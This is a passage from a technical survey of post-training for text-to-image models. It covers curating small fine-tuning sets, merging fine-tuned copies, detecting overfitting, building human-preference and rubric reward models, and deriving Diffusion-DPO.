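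These specialists judged composition, lighting, colour, and how well the subject stood out from the background. They also had to say whether a picture told a story and whether it was among the best they had ever seen of its kind.

The fine-tuning run used 64 images per step for at most 15,000 steps, or at most 960,000 images counting repeats. This is less than 0.1% of one pass through the pretraining collection, but up to 480 passes through the chosen set.

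Five annotators compared each pair of images without seeing the prompt. The fine-tuned model won 82.9% of comparisons with the base model on PartiPrompts, a public set of 1,600 prompts, and 91.2% on 2,100 prompts based on real users' requests. It also followed prompts better, winning 36.7% to 21.0% on PartiPrompts and 47.9% to 18.5% on the second set, with the rest tied. The team suspects that prompt adherence improved because the handwritten captions were more accurate than those used in pretraining.

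Dai and colleagues concluded that developers should always put quality before quantity. As evidence, they fine-tuned the base model on random subsets of the 2,000 images and compared the results with SDXL, a leading public model of the time. The base model won 24.8% of these comparisons on visual appeal. It won 60.3% after fine-tuning on 100 images, 63.2% after 1,000, and 67.0% after all 2,000, so the first 100 images brought most of the gain. This shows that a small amount of excellent data can improve a model substantially. But because every subset came from the same hand-picked pool, the experiment doesn't test whether a larger and somewhat worse set would have done better.

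### Why so few images are enough

As in pretraining, the network's best guess for a noisy mixture is an average over the training images that could have produced it:

$$v^*(x_t,t,c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon - x_0 \,\big|\, x_t, c\big], \qquad p(x_0\,|\,x_t,c) \;\propto\; p(x_t\,|\,x_0)\;p(x_0\,|\,c).$$

The last factor, $p(x_0|c)$, is how often each image appears with the caption in the training data. Changing the data therefore changes the model's best guess, even if the loss function stays the same. Emu's 2,000 fine-tuning photographs would have made up about one in 550,000 images in its pretraining collection. Fine-tuning used only these photographs, so the model's predictions moved towards their lighting, colours and composition.

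A picture of a corgi improves even when the set contains no corgis, probably because the same weights serve every subject. Training on photographs of a cake and a street changes the weights in different directions because the content differs, and these changes partly cancel. But both photographs have good light and strong contrast, so the changes that favour those qualities add up. Dai and colleagues likewise supposed that the base model could already make beautiful images and only needed steering towards them. Their gains extended to sketches and cartoons, although they had based their selection rules on photography. They warned that objects the model had barely learned in pretraining might still come out badly.

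### Midtraining

A developer who wants to add abilities therefore has to do it before SFT, and midtraining is usually the last chance. To choose images for midtraining, Lee, Millon and colleagues first list the visual domains they care about, then pick sources known for good images or a wide range of styles in each. For pretraining, they instead start from a general pool and remove what they don't want. Midtraining also makes the move from the broad pretraining collection to the SFT set less abrupt.

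ByteDance calls a similar stage continued training. For *Seedream 2.0* (2025), the team collected millions of hand-picked images from art, photography and design. Training on even that many images could lead to overfitting, so they mixed in pretraining images that had passed automatic quality checks. They also tagged each image for colour, lighting, texture and composition, and gave the network these tags as extra input. For the next version, described in *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), they trained captioning models to describe aesthetics, style and layout in professional terms, so that users could ask for these qualities by name.

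### Choosing the SFT set

SFT sets vary greatly in size. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a report on a family of image and video models, reports using 153,000 images, about 75 times as many as Emu used. The Seedream 2.0 team mentions a small number of carefully collected images. Krea's team also used a small set and found that once the set is large enough, quality matters far more than size.

According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, the Qwen team automates the selection by running the filters from earlier stages again with stricter thresholds and removing images that would unbalance the set. This requires little labour, but any bias in the filters, such as a scorer's preference for AI-generated images, also affects the selected set.

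In the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report*, Baidu's team first chooses domains in high demand, including posters, game screenshots, portraits, product-style photographs of objects and anime, then collects images for each and looks for a consistent style within it. The team also rewrites each caption into several forms that a user might type, from a few keywords to a detailed specification, which keeps the model from adapting too closely to the captioner's prose.

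Tencent's team combines the two approaches. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes SFT on human-annotated examples from domains such as landscapes, portraits and images with text, with higher-fidelity images in its later phases. For the later training stages in general, the team sets a separate aesthetic threshold for each genre. A single threshold could remove a genre that the scorer tends to rate low. *LongCat-Next* (2026), about a model that represents images as discrete tokens, describes another way to keep the images varied. Its developers cluster images by meaning and take the best image near the centre of each cluster, then add professional art and photographs and a set of images containing text.

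Selecting images by hand takes a manageable amount of time if automatic filters remove most of them first. At ten seconds per image, reviewing Emu's 200,000 candidates would take about 560 hours, and a second pass over the remaining 20,000 would take another 56. That effort seems worthwhile for a general-purpose model, since a single bad image in a set of 2,000 can come up hundreds of times in training.

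### Merging fine-tuned models

A model fine-tuned on portraits may get worse at posters. One remedy is to fine-tune several copies and combine them. The developer starts each copy from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), trains each on a different domain, and then averages the copies weight by weight. *Z-Image* gives the formula

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\theta_i ,$$

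where $\theta_i$ are the weights of copy $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its share. The shares normally add up to 1. The result is a single model of the original size, which runs no slower. The Z-Image team merges copies that lean towards different strengths, such as following instructions strictly or rendering attractively, and reports that the merged model is more stable than any of them.

Averaging two unrelated networks would produce nonsense. Here it works because all the copies started from the same weights $\theta_0$ and moved only a short way, so small changes to the weights have roughly additive effects on the output. Split each copy's movement into a part $s$ that all the copies share and a part $u_i$ of its own. The merged model is then

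$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_0 + s + \sum_i \alpha_i\,u_i .$$

Averaging the copies keeps all of the improvement they share. With nine copies weighted equally, each copy's own change shrinks to a ninth of its strength, which weakens its quirks but also its special skills.

The Kandinsky team found that fine-tuning on all 153,000 images at once kept the pictures from looking photographic, weakened prompt adherence and made text in the images worse. So they had a VLM sort the images into nine themes, such as people and nature, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each, and took a weighted average of the copies. They also stopped training each copy when its own test images began to show faults, so the improvement may owe as much to better stopping as to the averaging.

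Krea's team also merges domain-specific models, but found that the gains shrink in later stages because improvements in the different copies begin to conflict. In terms of the formula, $s$ is probably large early on because most copies need the same repairs, such as cleaner textures. After those repairs, mostly the $u_i$ remain. If one copy adds film grain and another removes it, averaging them cancels both changes.

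Developers also average snapshots of a model's weights from a single training run. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), on an image-editing model, describes keeping a moving average of the weights throughout SFT. This smooths out differences between snapshots but doesn't combine separately trained specialist models.

### When to stop

The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because a network can keep lowering its error on 2,000 images by memorising them. Dai and colleagues stopped training while the loss was still falling, since training longer on so few images caused overfitting and made the model less general.

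The number of passes through the set (steps times batch size divided by set size) is more informative to a developer than the number of steps. Kandinsky's copies also trained on 64 images per step, with a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. At that batch size, Emu's 15,000 steps would be only about six passes through Kandinsky's full set. The Kandinsky team stopped training each copy when test images showed distorted shapes or false colours, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

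Some models overfit sooner than others. *MANZANO* (2025) describes a model with an autoregressive core that both interprets and generates images. The model overfitted a set of real images that its developers considered sufficient for an ordinary diffusion model. They added 90,000 image-text pairs from public datasets and 4 million images made by another generator. Yet Emu's recipe of fine-tuning on 2,000 images also improved a transformer that predicts image tokens, although not one by one in a fixed order. Architecture may affect how many images a model needs, but the published results don't give a rule for predicting the number.

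### Signs of damage

The first sign of overfitting is that the same face, pose or camera angle appears for unrelated prompts, and some outputs closely resemble images from the SFT set. To detect this, a developer can generate images from prompts outside the set and search the set for each image's nearest neighbours, using the same feature vectors as in deduplication.

A model can also acquire a house style without copying any particular image. Wu and colleagues describe how longer SFT pushes outputs towards the most frequent patterns in the fine-tuning set, making pictures sharper but more conventional. The selection rules influence which patterns are most frequent. Emu's annotators favoured vibrant colours and avoided monochrome images, so a model tuned on their choices might make a picture dramatic when it was meant to be plain. Developers can test for this with prompts for images the selection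 rules discouraged, such as an overcast snapshot or a grey pencil drawing. They should also generate several images per prompt and check whether these vary less than the base model's.

A model can lose the ability to draw rare subjects because common ones dominate the small set. During SFT, *Z-Image* searches the captions to score how rare each image's concepts are, and samples images with rare concepts more often. This can protect only the subjects in the SFT set. For other subjects, the simplest check is to prompt the model after each stage with a fixed list of rare subjects that the base model could draw.

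Fine-tuning improved prompt adherence in Emu, but *Seedream 2.0* reports that SFT on highly artistic images inevitably weakens it, and describes a resampling method to limit the loss. Captions may explain the difference. Emu's handwritten captions were better than the noisy ones its base model had learned from, while Seedream's base model had already trained on detailed captions and had less to gain.

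### What good examples can't teach

An SFT set contains only good examples, and the loss is never computed on the model's own outputs. Suppose a model draws a sixth finger on one hand in ten. Nothing in SFT identifies the extra finger as a mistake. Training only makes images like the chosen ones more likely, so bad hands become rarer as a side effect. The base model was already trained on many normal hands, so a few thousand more may not help much.

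SFT is better at correcting faults that affect the whole picture. Krea's team found it particularly helpful against oversaturated colours and poor textures, which earlier versions of the model often produced. Every part of a carefully selected photograph counteracts such faults.

The Seedream 2.0 team added generated images to the SFT set, labelled as negative samples, so that the model would learn to tell them from real ones. The team reports more natural results. But the label applies to the whole image, so a generated picture that is good except for one bad hand is still labelled entirely negative. To correct specific mistakes, a developer has to compare or score the model's own outputs, as the later stages of alignment tuning do.

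### Dropping SFT: NextStep-1.1

If the later stages do the correcting, a developer might leave SFT out. StepFun's *NextStep-1.1* (2026), an update to an autoregressive image generator, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The company published the number of training steps for both versions:

| Stage | NextStep-1 | NextStep-1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at 256 pixels | 200,000 | 500,000 |
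| Pretraining at 512 pixels | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Annealing on curated images | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| SFT | 10,000 | 0 |
| Last stage | 300 (DPO) | 1,000 (GRPO) |

StepFun reports substantially better images and fewer visible failures, so a separate SFT stage isn't always necessary before reinforcement learning. But the model still trained on selected images during annealing, the final part of pretraining, which used high-quality curated data. This phase served much the same purpose as midtraining and was twice as long as the SFT stage that StepFun dropped.

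The results also don't show that dropping SFT helped, because the new version differed in other ways, any of which could account for its better images. It had two and a half times as much training at 256 pixels, a fifth as much at 512, and GRPO in place of DPO. StepFun's first attempt at reinforcement learning on the model without SFT was unstable, and the reward for human preference fell during training. The company traced this to the training algorithm and fixed it by changing the algorithm, but didn't report whether a model with SFT would have been more stable.

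StepFun could settle the question by giving one copy of the annealed model the 10,000 steps of SFT, leaving another without it, and putting both through the same reinforcement learning. Until someone does, a developer with a good midtraining set can reasonably try skipping SFT, but should keep a fine-tuned version for comparison.

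## Collecting human judgments and building reward models

To correct a generator's specific mistakes, people have to judge images that it made. Reinforcement learning needs more scores than people can supply, so a reward model has to score images in their place. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which the generator made 1,152 images per round for 150 rounds. At ten seconds an image, one person would need 480 hours to score a single run.

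### Who judges, and by what rules

Krea's team gets the last part of its preference data from in-house annotators who know the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. Most of Ban's team works at Arena, a company whose public leaderboard lets visitors vote between images from two unnamed models. Ban and colleagues collected about 5 million of these votes between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than 100 models, and removed careless voters and poor prompts. In-house annotators can learn detailed rules and spot subtle faults, while public votes cover a wider range of requests but reflect each voter's own criteria.

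Written rules help because two images often differ in several ways at once. Xu and colleagues' annotators compare pairs by consistency with the prompt, structural distortion, texture, and aesthetic appeal, in that order. They prefer an image with the right number of dogs to one with better light. Strong generators usually get the content and structure right, so most choices depend on texture and appeal. The annotators also flag distorted text and distorted human figures separately.

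Other annotators for the same team score single images from 1 to 5, once for quality (clarity, lighting, colour, texture) and once for fidelity (correct structure, plausible physics, no artefacts typical of AI). Unlike a choice between two images for a prompt, scores can show that both are bad. But raters use scales differently, and if one gives everything half a point less than another, the difference adds noise to the labels. Pairwise comparisons avoid this because the same person judges both images. They also distinguish between images that would both score 4.

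### Public preference datasets

Much of the research on reward models uses three collections from 2023: ImageRewardDB, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2, the second version of the Human Preference Dataset. ImageRewardDB has about 130,000 pairs, according to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Pick-a-Pic records users' choices between images, with an identifier for each user. Each collection has its own scorer (ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2), built on CLIP or a similar small model.

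HPSv3 followed in 2025. It started from a VLM with 7 billion parameters and learned from about 1.2 million pairs. These came from a new dataset, HPDv3, from parts of the three older ones, and from choices by users of the image service Midjourney. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, report how often each scorer picks the image that people preferred:

| Test set | CLIP, without preference training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
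|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 57.1% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 60.8% | 61.1% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| HPDv2 | 65.1% | 74.0% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| HPDv3 | 48.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 76.9% |

On HPDv3, which contains images from newer generators, the 2023 scorers agree with people only 59 to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

No scorer can reach 100% accuracy in predicting people's preferences, because people disagree. If a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular image in a pair, two random people agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, while a perfect scorer, which always picks the popular image, matches one person's label with probability $q$. Su and colleagues cite agreement between annotators as low as 73% in preference data. At that rate, the maximum accuracy is 84% if every pair is equally contentious, but 73% if people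 are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be close to the maximum or well below it, and a developer needs the agreement rate for the same data to tell which.

Training a reward model on more votes seems to help. Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev with versions of their reward model trained on different numbers of pairs, combined with other rewards. Gemini, Google's VLM, then compared each trained generator's images with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts. The trained generator won 53.7% of comparisons with 10,000 pairs, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. Each figure comes from one run and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so only the gain from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs is large enough to be convincing.

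The same team also trained a generator with the full recipe using PickScore, a scorer from 2023, in place of the new one. With Gemini as the judge, the generator trained with the new scorer won 66.0% of comparisons, against 62.6% for the PickScore version. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, the PickScore version did better, winning 62.3% against 57.2%. A developer can therefore start with a public scorer and good companion rewards, and collecting millions of votes looks like an improvement to make later.

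### Turning judgments into a score

The usual way to learn from pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one image depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $x_w$ is the winner, $x_l$ the loser and $r$ the reward model. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Training minimises

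$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big),$$

averaged over the pairs, which pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down until the gaps match people's choices. Only the gaps matter. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a 3 for a portrait and a 3 for a poster need not mean the same thing.

Scores from 1 to 5 allow ordinary regression. If $y$ is the score a person gave, the pointwise loss is

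$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = \big(r(x,c) - y\big)^2 .$$

A VLM produces words rather than decimal numbers, but it assigns a probability to every word it might produce. Xu and colleagues have theirs answer with a digit from 1 to 5 and use the average, weighted by probability:

$$r(x,c) = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s\; p(s \mid x,c).$$

If the probabilities of the scores 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the reward is

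$$0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.60 + 1.25 = 3.70 .$$

Using the VLM's most likely digit as the score would give 4, but many other images for the same prompt would also get 4, and tied scores give reinforcement learning no basis for favoring one image over another. The probability-weighted average reflects small differences. Moving 0.05 of the probability from 3 to 5, for example, raises it from 3.70 to 3.80. However, the average doesn't show how spread out the probabilities are. A VLM that puts 0.325 on 1 and 0.675 on 5, as it might for an image people either love or hate, also gives 3.70.

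### Pairs against scores: Qwen and Krea

Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on pairwise comparisons and another on scores, starting from the same kind of VLM, and used each for reinforcement learning. They found that the model trained on scores led to finer textures and fewer artefacts, and adopted it throughout. As evidence, they show sample images for three prompts. They attribute the improvement to scores recording how good an image is, rather than only which of two images is better.

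I expect that to matter less than it sounds, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of the images for a prompt, which removes the absolute level. Scores may still have trained the reward model to detect more. But the two sets of labels also differed in content. The people who gave scores judged only quality and fidelity, on prompts derived from portrait photographs, while those who compared pairs put prompt consistency first.

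Krea's team chose a Bradley–Terry scorer trained on pairs, but it was answering another question. It already had pairs, and compared this scorer with a VLM that looks at both images and names the better one. The VLM can reason about the differences, but it may favour whichever image comes first, and it takes far more compute. For 24 images from one prompt, a scorer needs 24 passes. Comparing every pair takes 276, or 552 in both orders. Krea's team judged the scorer the best compromise between efficiency and quality. (It calls this scorer "pointwise" because it rates one image at a time, although the labels are pairs.)

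The two teams don't contradict each other, and neither has settled whether pairs or scores make better labels. A fair test would give the same raters the same images and rules, with equal hours spent on scores and on pairs. Each resulting reward model would then be used to tune the same image model with identical reinforcement learning, repeated over several random seeds, and people who didn't know which reward model had been used would compare the outputs. Xu's team could run part of this test without new labels by converting its scores into pairs, wherever it has scores for several images from one prompt, and training on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. If that model did as well as the pointwise one, the pointwise model's performance would be due to its labels rather than its loss.

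### What preference scorers fail to see

Both losses can reward an image for looks that have nothing to do with the prompt. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, showed how this happens in scorers built on CLIP. Such a scorer turns the image into a vector $u$ and the prompt into a vector $p$, and multiplies them. The prompt vectors all lean in a common direction $V$, so each one splits into a part of its own, $p_\perp$, and a share $\eta$ of $V$:

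$$r = u\cdot p = u\cdot p_\perp + \eta\,(u\cdot V).$$

The last term ranks images the same way whatever the prompt. In PickScore it favours rich detail and orderly layouts over dull pictures with large blank areas, so a logo on a white background scores low on this term even when the prompt describes one. The team found that this term caused much of the sameness in Stable Diffusion v1.5's images after tuning, and they reduced that sameness by giving the term less weight.

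Reward models that start from a VLM still make mistakes about counts, positions and attributes. Su and colleagues gave reward models one image and two captions, a correct one and one with a wrong count, position or attribute. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored close to chance on several of these tests. The VLM that the team took as HPSv3's starting point averaged 89.4% before preference training, while HPSv3 averaged 76.5%. HPSv3 was, however, about ten points better than the VLM at predicting people's choices on ImageRewardDB. Gentler fine-tuning prevented little of the drop in caption accuracy, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original VLM's didn't help.

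Their remedy was to add training pairs with one image and two captions, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". To see why this works, write a score as $r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$, where $a$ is the general appeal of the image and $m$ is how well it fits the prompt. For an ordinary pair the gap is

$$\big[a(x_w)-a(x_l)\big] + \big[m(x_w,c)-m(x_l,c)\big],$$

and a reward model can get most answers right through $a$ alone. With a single image, $a$ cancels and only the fit to the caption is left to learn.

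The team made about 37,000 such pairs from existing question-and-answer datasets and mixed them with 120,000 ordinary ones. The resulting 2-billion-parameter scorer predicted people's choices about as well as HPSv3 (66.3% against 66.8%) and recognised image content much more accurately. When it was used to select the best of 50 images from the fast generator FLUX.1-Schnell, the GenEval score was 78.1%, against 75.7% with the next-best scorer. It also raised GenEval scores more than the other scorers did when used as a training reward. GenEval tests the same skills as the added pairs, which favours this scorer. The study shows that recognising image content more accurately makes a scorer better at improving prompt adherence, but not that it makes the scorer better at predicting people's preferences.

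"Visual reasoning" in that study means reading the picture correctly. A separate question is whether a reward model should write out its reasoning before it answers, as Xu's team has its VLMs do. In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) tested a public scorer, UnifiedReward, both ways. Writing out its reasoning raised its accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 48.5% to 59.9% but lowered it slightly on three other sets of users' choices.

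### Object detectors and text recognition

For some requests, a program can check the image without a model of human preferences. GenEval does this with an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object it recognises. For "three red apples", the program counts the boxes labelled "apple" and checks the colour inside each. Developers can use these checks as a reward. The results are easy to interpret, but the checks cover only objects the detector can recognise and relations someone has programmed, and they ignore how good the image looks.

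Ban and colleagues reproduced a published recipe that adds detector and text-recognition rewards to older preference scorers. On prompts from real users, Gemini judged the resulting images better than the original generator's in only 29.0% of cases. The recipe has too many parts to attribute this result to the detector, but the result shows that passing such checks doesn't ensure a better image.

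Text rewards compare what the prompt asked for with what a reader finds in the image. Ban's team has a VLM transcribe the image without seeing the prompt, so that it can't guess the intended words. Each requested phrase then earns

$$0.5\cdot\text{exact} + 0.3\cdot\text{similarity} + 0.2\cdot\text{words found}.$$

If a sign should read "OPEN DAILY" but reads "OPEN DALY", the exact match is 0, the similarity is about 0.95 and half the words are right, for a reward of about 0.39. An all-or-nothing check would give both this near miss and scribble 0, so training could not favor the near miss. The formula scores only the requested phrases, so gibberish elsewhere in the picture does not lower the reward. The team added this reward for the generator Ideogram 4, whose lettering had gotten worse under the other rewards.

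### Rubrics

A rubric reward extends such checks to almost any prompt. A language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, and a VLM answers them for each image. Ban and colleagues had Gemini write 182,230 questions for 10,000 prompts, an average of 18 each, before training began. The questions form a tree. For "a red cup to the left of two plates", the VLM first checks for a cup and for plates, then checks whether the cup is red, whether there are two plates, and whether the cup is on the left. If there is no cup, the VLM skips the questions about its colour and position, which count as failed. An image with two plates and no cup therefore scores 2 out of 5, while one with two plates and a blue cup to their left scores 4.

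Scoring an image against a rubric of questions measures fine detail that a single overall score tends to miss, and developers can see which questions the image failed. Krea's team uses rubrics for prompt adherence and lettering. But the quality of the questions depends on the language model that writes them, and Ban's team did not check the questions about requested content by hand.

A list of wanted things also doesn't cover unwanted ones. One prompt described children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on a rubric and a preference reward added a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toys easier to recognise. The team therefore wrote a further 26,213 questions about unrequested additions. It applies them only to the roughly 3,100 prompts that leave no room for invention, since an added figure may be welcome with a more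 open prompt such as "a country road in an Impressionist style".

Rubrics that check for requested content don't measure how attractive an image is. When FLUX.2-dev was trained only on these rubric questions, its images lost detail and won just 36.6% of comparisons with the original model's. Training on the preference reward alone gave a win rate of 50.7%, about even with the original, and training on both gave 58.9%. General-purpose VLMs also overlook some obvious defects, such as extra fingers.

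### How well the image predicts the prompt

*PromptEcho* avoids both human labels and written questions. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, show the image to an unmodified VLM together with an instruction $q$ to describe it in detail. They don't let the VLM write anything. They measure how probable it finds the original prompt as the description:

$$r(x,c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_i \mid c_{<i}, x, q),$$

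where $c_i$ is the $i$-th token of the prompt and $|c|$ is the number of tokens. If the prompt mentions a green umbrella and the picture shows one, "green" and "umbrella" are likely words and the reward is high. Words such as "the" are easy to predict whatever the picture, so they add nearly the same amount for every image and drop out when GRPO compares images for one prompt.

The team tuned Z-Image with this reward, using a Qwen VLM with 32 billion parameters. Gemini judged that the tuned model followed the prompt better in 61.5% of cases and the original in 34.7%. GenEval rose from 0.75 to 0.82, although the training prompts were very different from GenEval's. When the team instead used scores generated by the same VLM as the reward, the tuned model did slightly worse than the original, winning 28.0% of comparisons to the original's 31.3%. The VLM had often given every image for a prompt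 the same score. These scores were whole numbers, so the result doesn't show how *PromptEcho* would compare with the probability-weighted average that Xu's team uses.

Averaging over a long prompt also reduces the penalty for small errors. If a wrong count lowers the probability of the word "three" from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward for a 300-token prompt falls by only $\ln 9 / 300 \approx 0.007$. Liu, He and colleagues warn that the method may not work where the VLM lacks expertise, as with photographic aesthetics or subtle spelling mistakes. But a developer who wants better prompt adherence and has no budget for annotation could reasonably try the method first.

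### Rewards from a generator's own features

A network that can draw a convincing hand must represent something about how hands look, and Yang and colleagues use such representations to judge images. They give the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large a prompt and a finished image with 0.5% noise, then read the network's internal features at four depths. A small added network turns these features into a score, and they train the whole model on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

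Trained on the same data mixture as HPSv3, DiT-Reward predicted people's choices slightly more accurately on all four test sets, for example 77.6% against 76.9% on HPDv3. It also ran 1.65 times as fast because it can score a latent directly, without first decoding it into an image. This works only if the generator being trained uses the same latent space as DiT-Reward.

The team then tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with each scorer. GPT-5's average rating over the run was 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, compared with 7.29 for the untuned model. DiT-Reward led to better realism and detail, while HPSv3 led to better prompt adherence. Too much tuning produced harsh colours and contrast with HPSv3, and muted colours and stray faces with DiT-Reward. Both scorers were trained on the same human choices, so a scorer's preferences evidently depend on its underlying network as well as on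 the people who labelled the data.

### Whose taste a reward model averages

Giving each image a single score treats all raters as if they had the same taste. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a painterly version of a scene and 40% a photographic one. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss then gives the painterly version a score higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If tuning maximizes reward minus a distance penalty of strength $\beta$, and the two versions were equally likely before tuning, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model reproduces the 60–40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 58 to 1, so 98% of the outputs are painterly even though only 60% of raters preferred that style.

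The choice of raters therefore has a large effect on the model, even when there are few of them. Xu and colleagues train a separate reward model for portraits on ratings of facial attractiveness, skin and hair, so the generator learns to produce faces that those raters find attractive. Su and colleagues found that training with HPSv3 pushed a generator towards conventionally attractive, photorealistic faces even when the prompt asked for a flat vector logo. Ban's version of FLUX.2-dev gained 69 Elo points on Arena's leaderboard, but its reward model was based on votes from visitors to the same leaderboard. The gain shows that the model suits Arena's voters, but other people might see less improvement.

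One alternative is to predict each person's choices separately. PIGReward, by Lee, Heo and Lee, starts from a few of a user's past choices. A VLM writes down why the user might have preferred each image. A second VLM uses these notes to work out what the user cares about, scores two new images on those points and picks one. PIGReward needs no retraining for a new user.

To test PIGReward, the researchers built PIGBench, in which 75 users each ranked between 5 and 15 sets of four images. PIGReward predicted 84.9% of choices, compared with 67.9% for the best general scorer and 64.2% for GPT-4o given the same history. Nearly all the published percentages for this test are multiples of 1/106, so it probably had about 106 comparisons and a margin of error of about 7 points either way. PIGReward's lead is larger than that, but the researchers had removed image sets that were unlikely to divide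 people, which favours a personalised method. On Pick-a-Pic, where they had not selected for disagreement, PIGReward reached 63.8%, only about two points above an ordinary VLM with the same history.

Lee, Heo and Lee apply the reward to a language model that rewrites prompts and leave the image generator unchanged. This is the practical approach for a product with many users, because one generator can serve them all. However, it requires preference data that records who made each choice.

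## Training directly on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists three drawbacks of training with a reward model: every update needs new images from the current model, several large networks have to be kept running, and the generator can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues devised DPO for language models in 2023, and later that year Wallace and colleagues adapted it to image models as Diffusion-DPO.

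### From rewards to denoising errors

The derivation starts from the objective of reward minus distance from the reference model. Its exact solution $\pi^*(x|c)$ multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r(x,c)/\beta)$ and divides them by a normalising constant $Z(c)$. This constant sums over every possible image, so nobody can compute it. DPO gets around this by solving for the reward, as Ouyang and colleagues set out:

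$$r(x,c) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(x|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

Apart from a constant for each prompt, an image's reward is therefore a measure of how much more likely the tuned model is to make it than the reference model. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_w|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w|c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_l|c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l|c)}\right).$$

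A flow or diffusion model can't compute these probabilities in practice, so Wallace and colleagues replaced the probability of the finished image with the probability of the whole path from noise to image. If the sampler adds a little noise at each step, every step has a simple Gaussian probability, and the path's log-probability is a sum over the steps.

The preference data contain only finished images, and *Inversion-DPO* (2025) explains that sampling the paths by which the model would have reached them is intractable. Diffusion-DPO instead adds random noise to the finished image, as in pretraining, and uses the noisy versions in place of the path. It also replaces the sum over all steps with a single timestep drawn at random. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the average of these single-step losses is never smaller than the loss for the full sum, so training lowers an upper bound on the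 full loss.

At a single step, the two models' Gaussians have the same width and differ only in their centres. The ratio of their probabilities then reduces to a difference between squared errors. For a flow model, let

$$e_\theta(x) = \big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x)\big\|^2$$

be the error on a noisy version $x_t$ of image $x$, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ the reference model's error on the same input. The final loss is

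$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-s\,m\big), \qquad m = \big[e_\theta(x_w)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)\big] - \big[e_\theta(x_l)-e_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)\big].$$

The original version was written for diffusion models and measures the error in the predicted noise rather than in the predicted velocity. The scale factor $s$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the timestep.

The first bracket is negative when the model predicts the preferred image better than the reference model does. The second is positive when the model predicts the rejected image worse than the reference model does. Each bracket subtracts the reference model's error because some images are harder to predict than others regardless of quality. For example, a forest is harder to predict than a blank wall.

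The gradient of the loss is

$$s\,\sigma(s\,m)\,\big[\nabla e_\theta(x_w) - \nabla e_\theta(x_l)\big].$$

Its weight is $s/2$ at the start and shrinks towards zero once the model separates the pair, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Each pair takes four passes, one per image through the model in training and one per image through the reference model. Training doesn't require generating any images.

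As a simplification, the loss applies each pair's preference label at every noise level. Two portraits that differ only in skin texture are almost identical under heavy noise, yet the loss still pushes the model to favor one. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies this as a key limitation and describes variants that use separate preference judgments or weights for each denoising step.

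### The original experiment

Wallace and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2. *ToPO* (2026), which used the same dataset, reports that it contains 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts after excluding the roughly 12% of comparisons that were ties. Human raters preferred the tuned SDXL to the original in about 70% of comparisons on PartiPrompts.

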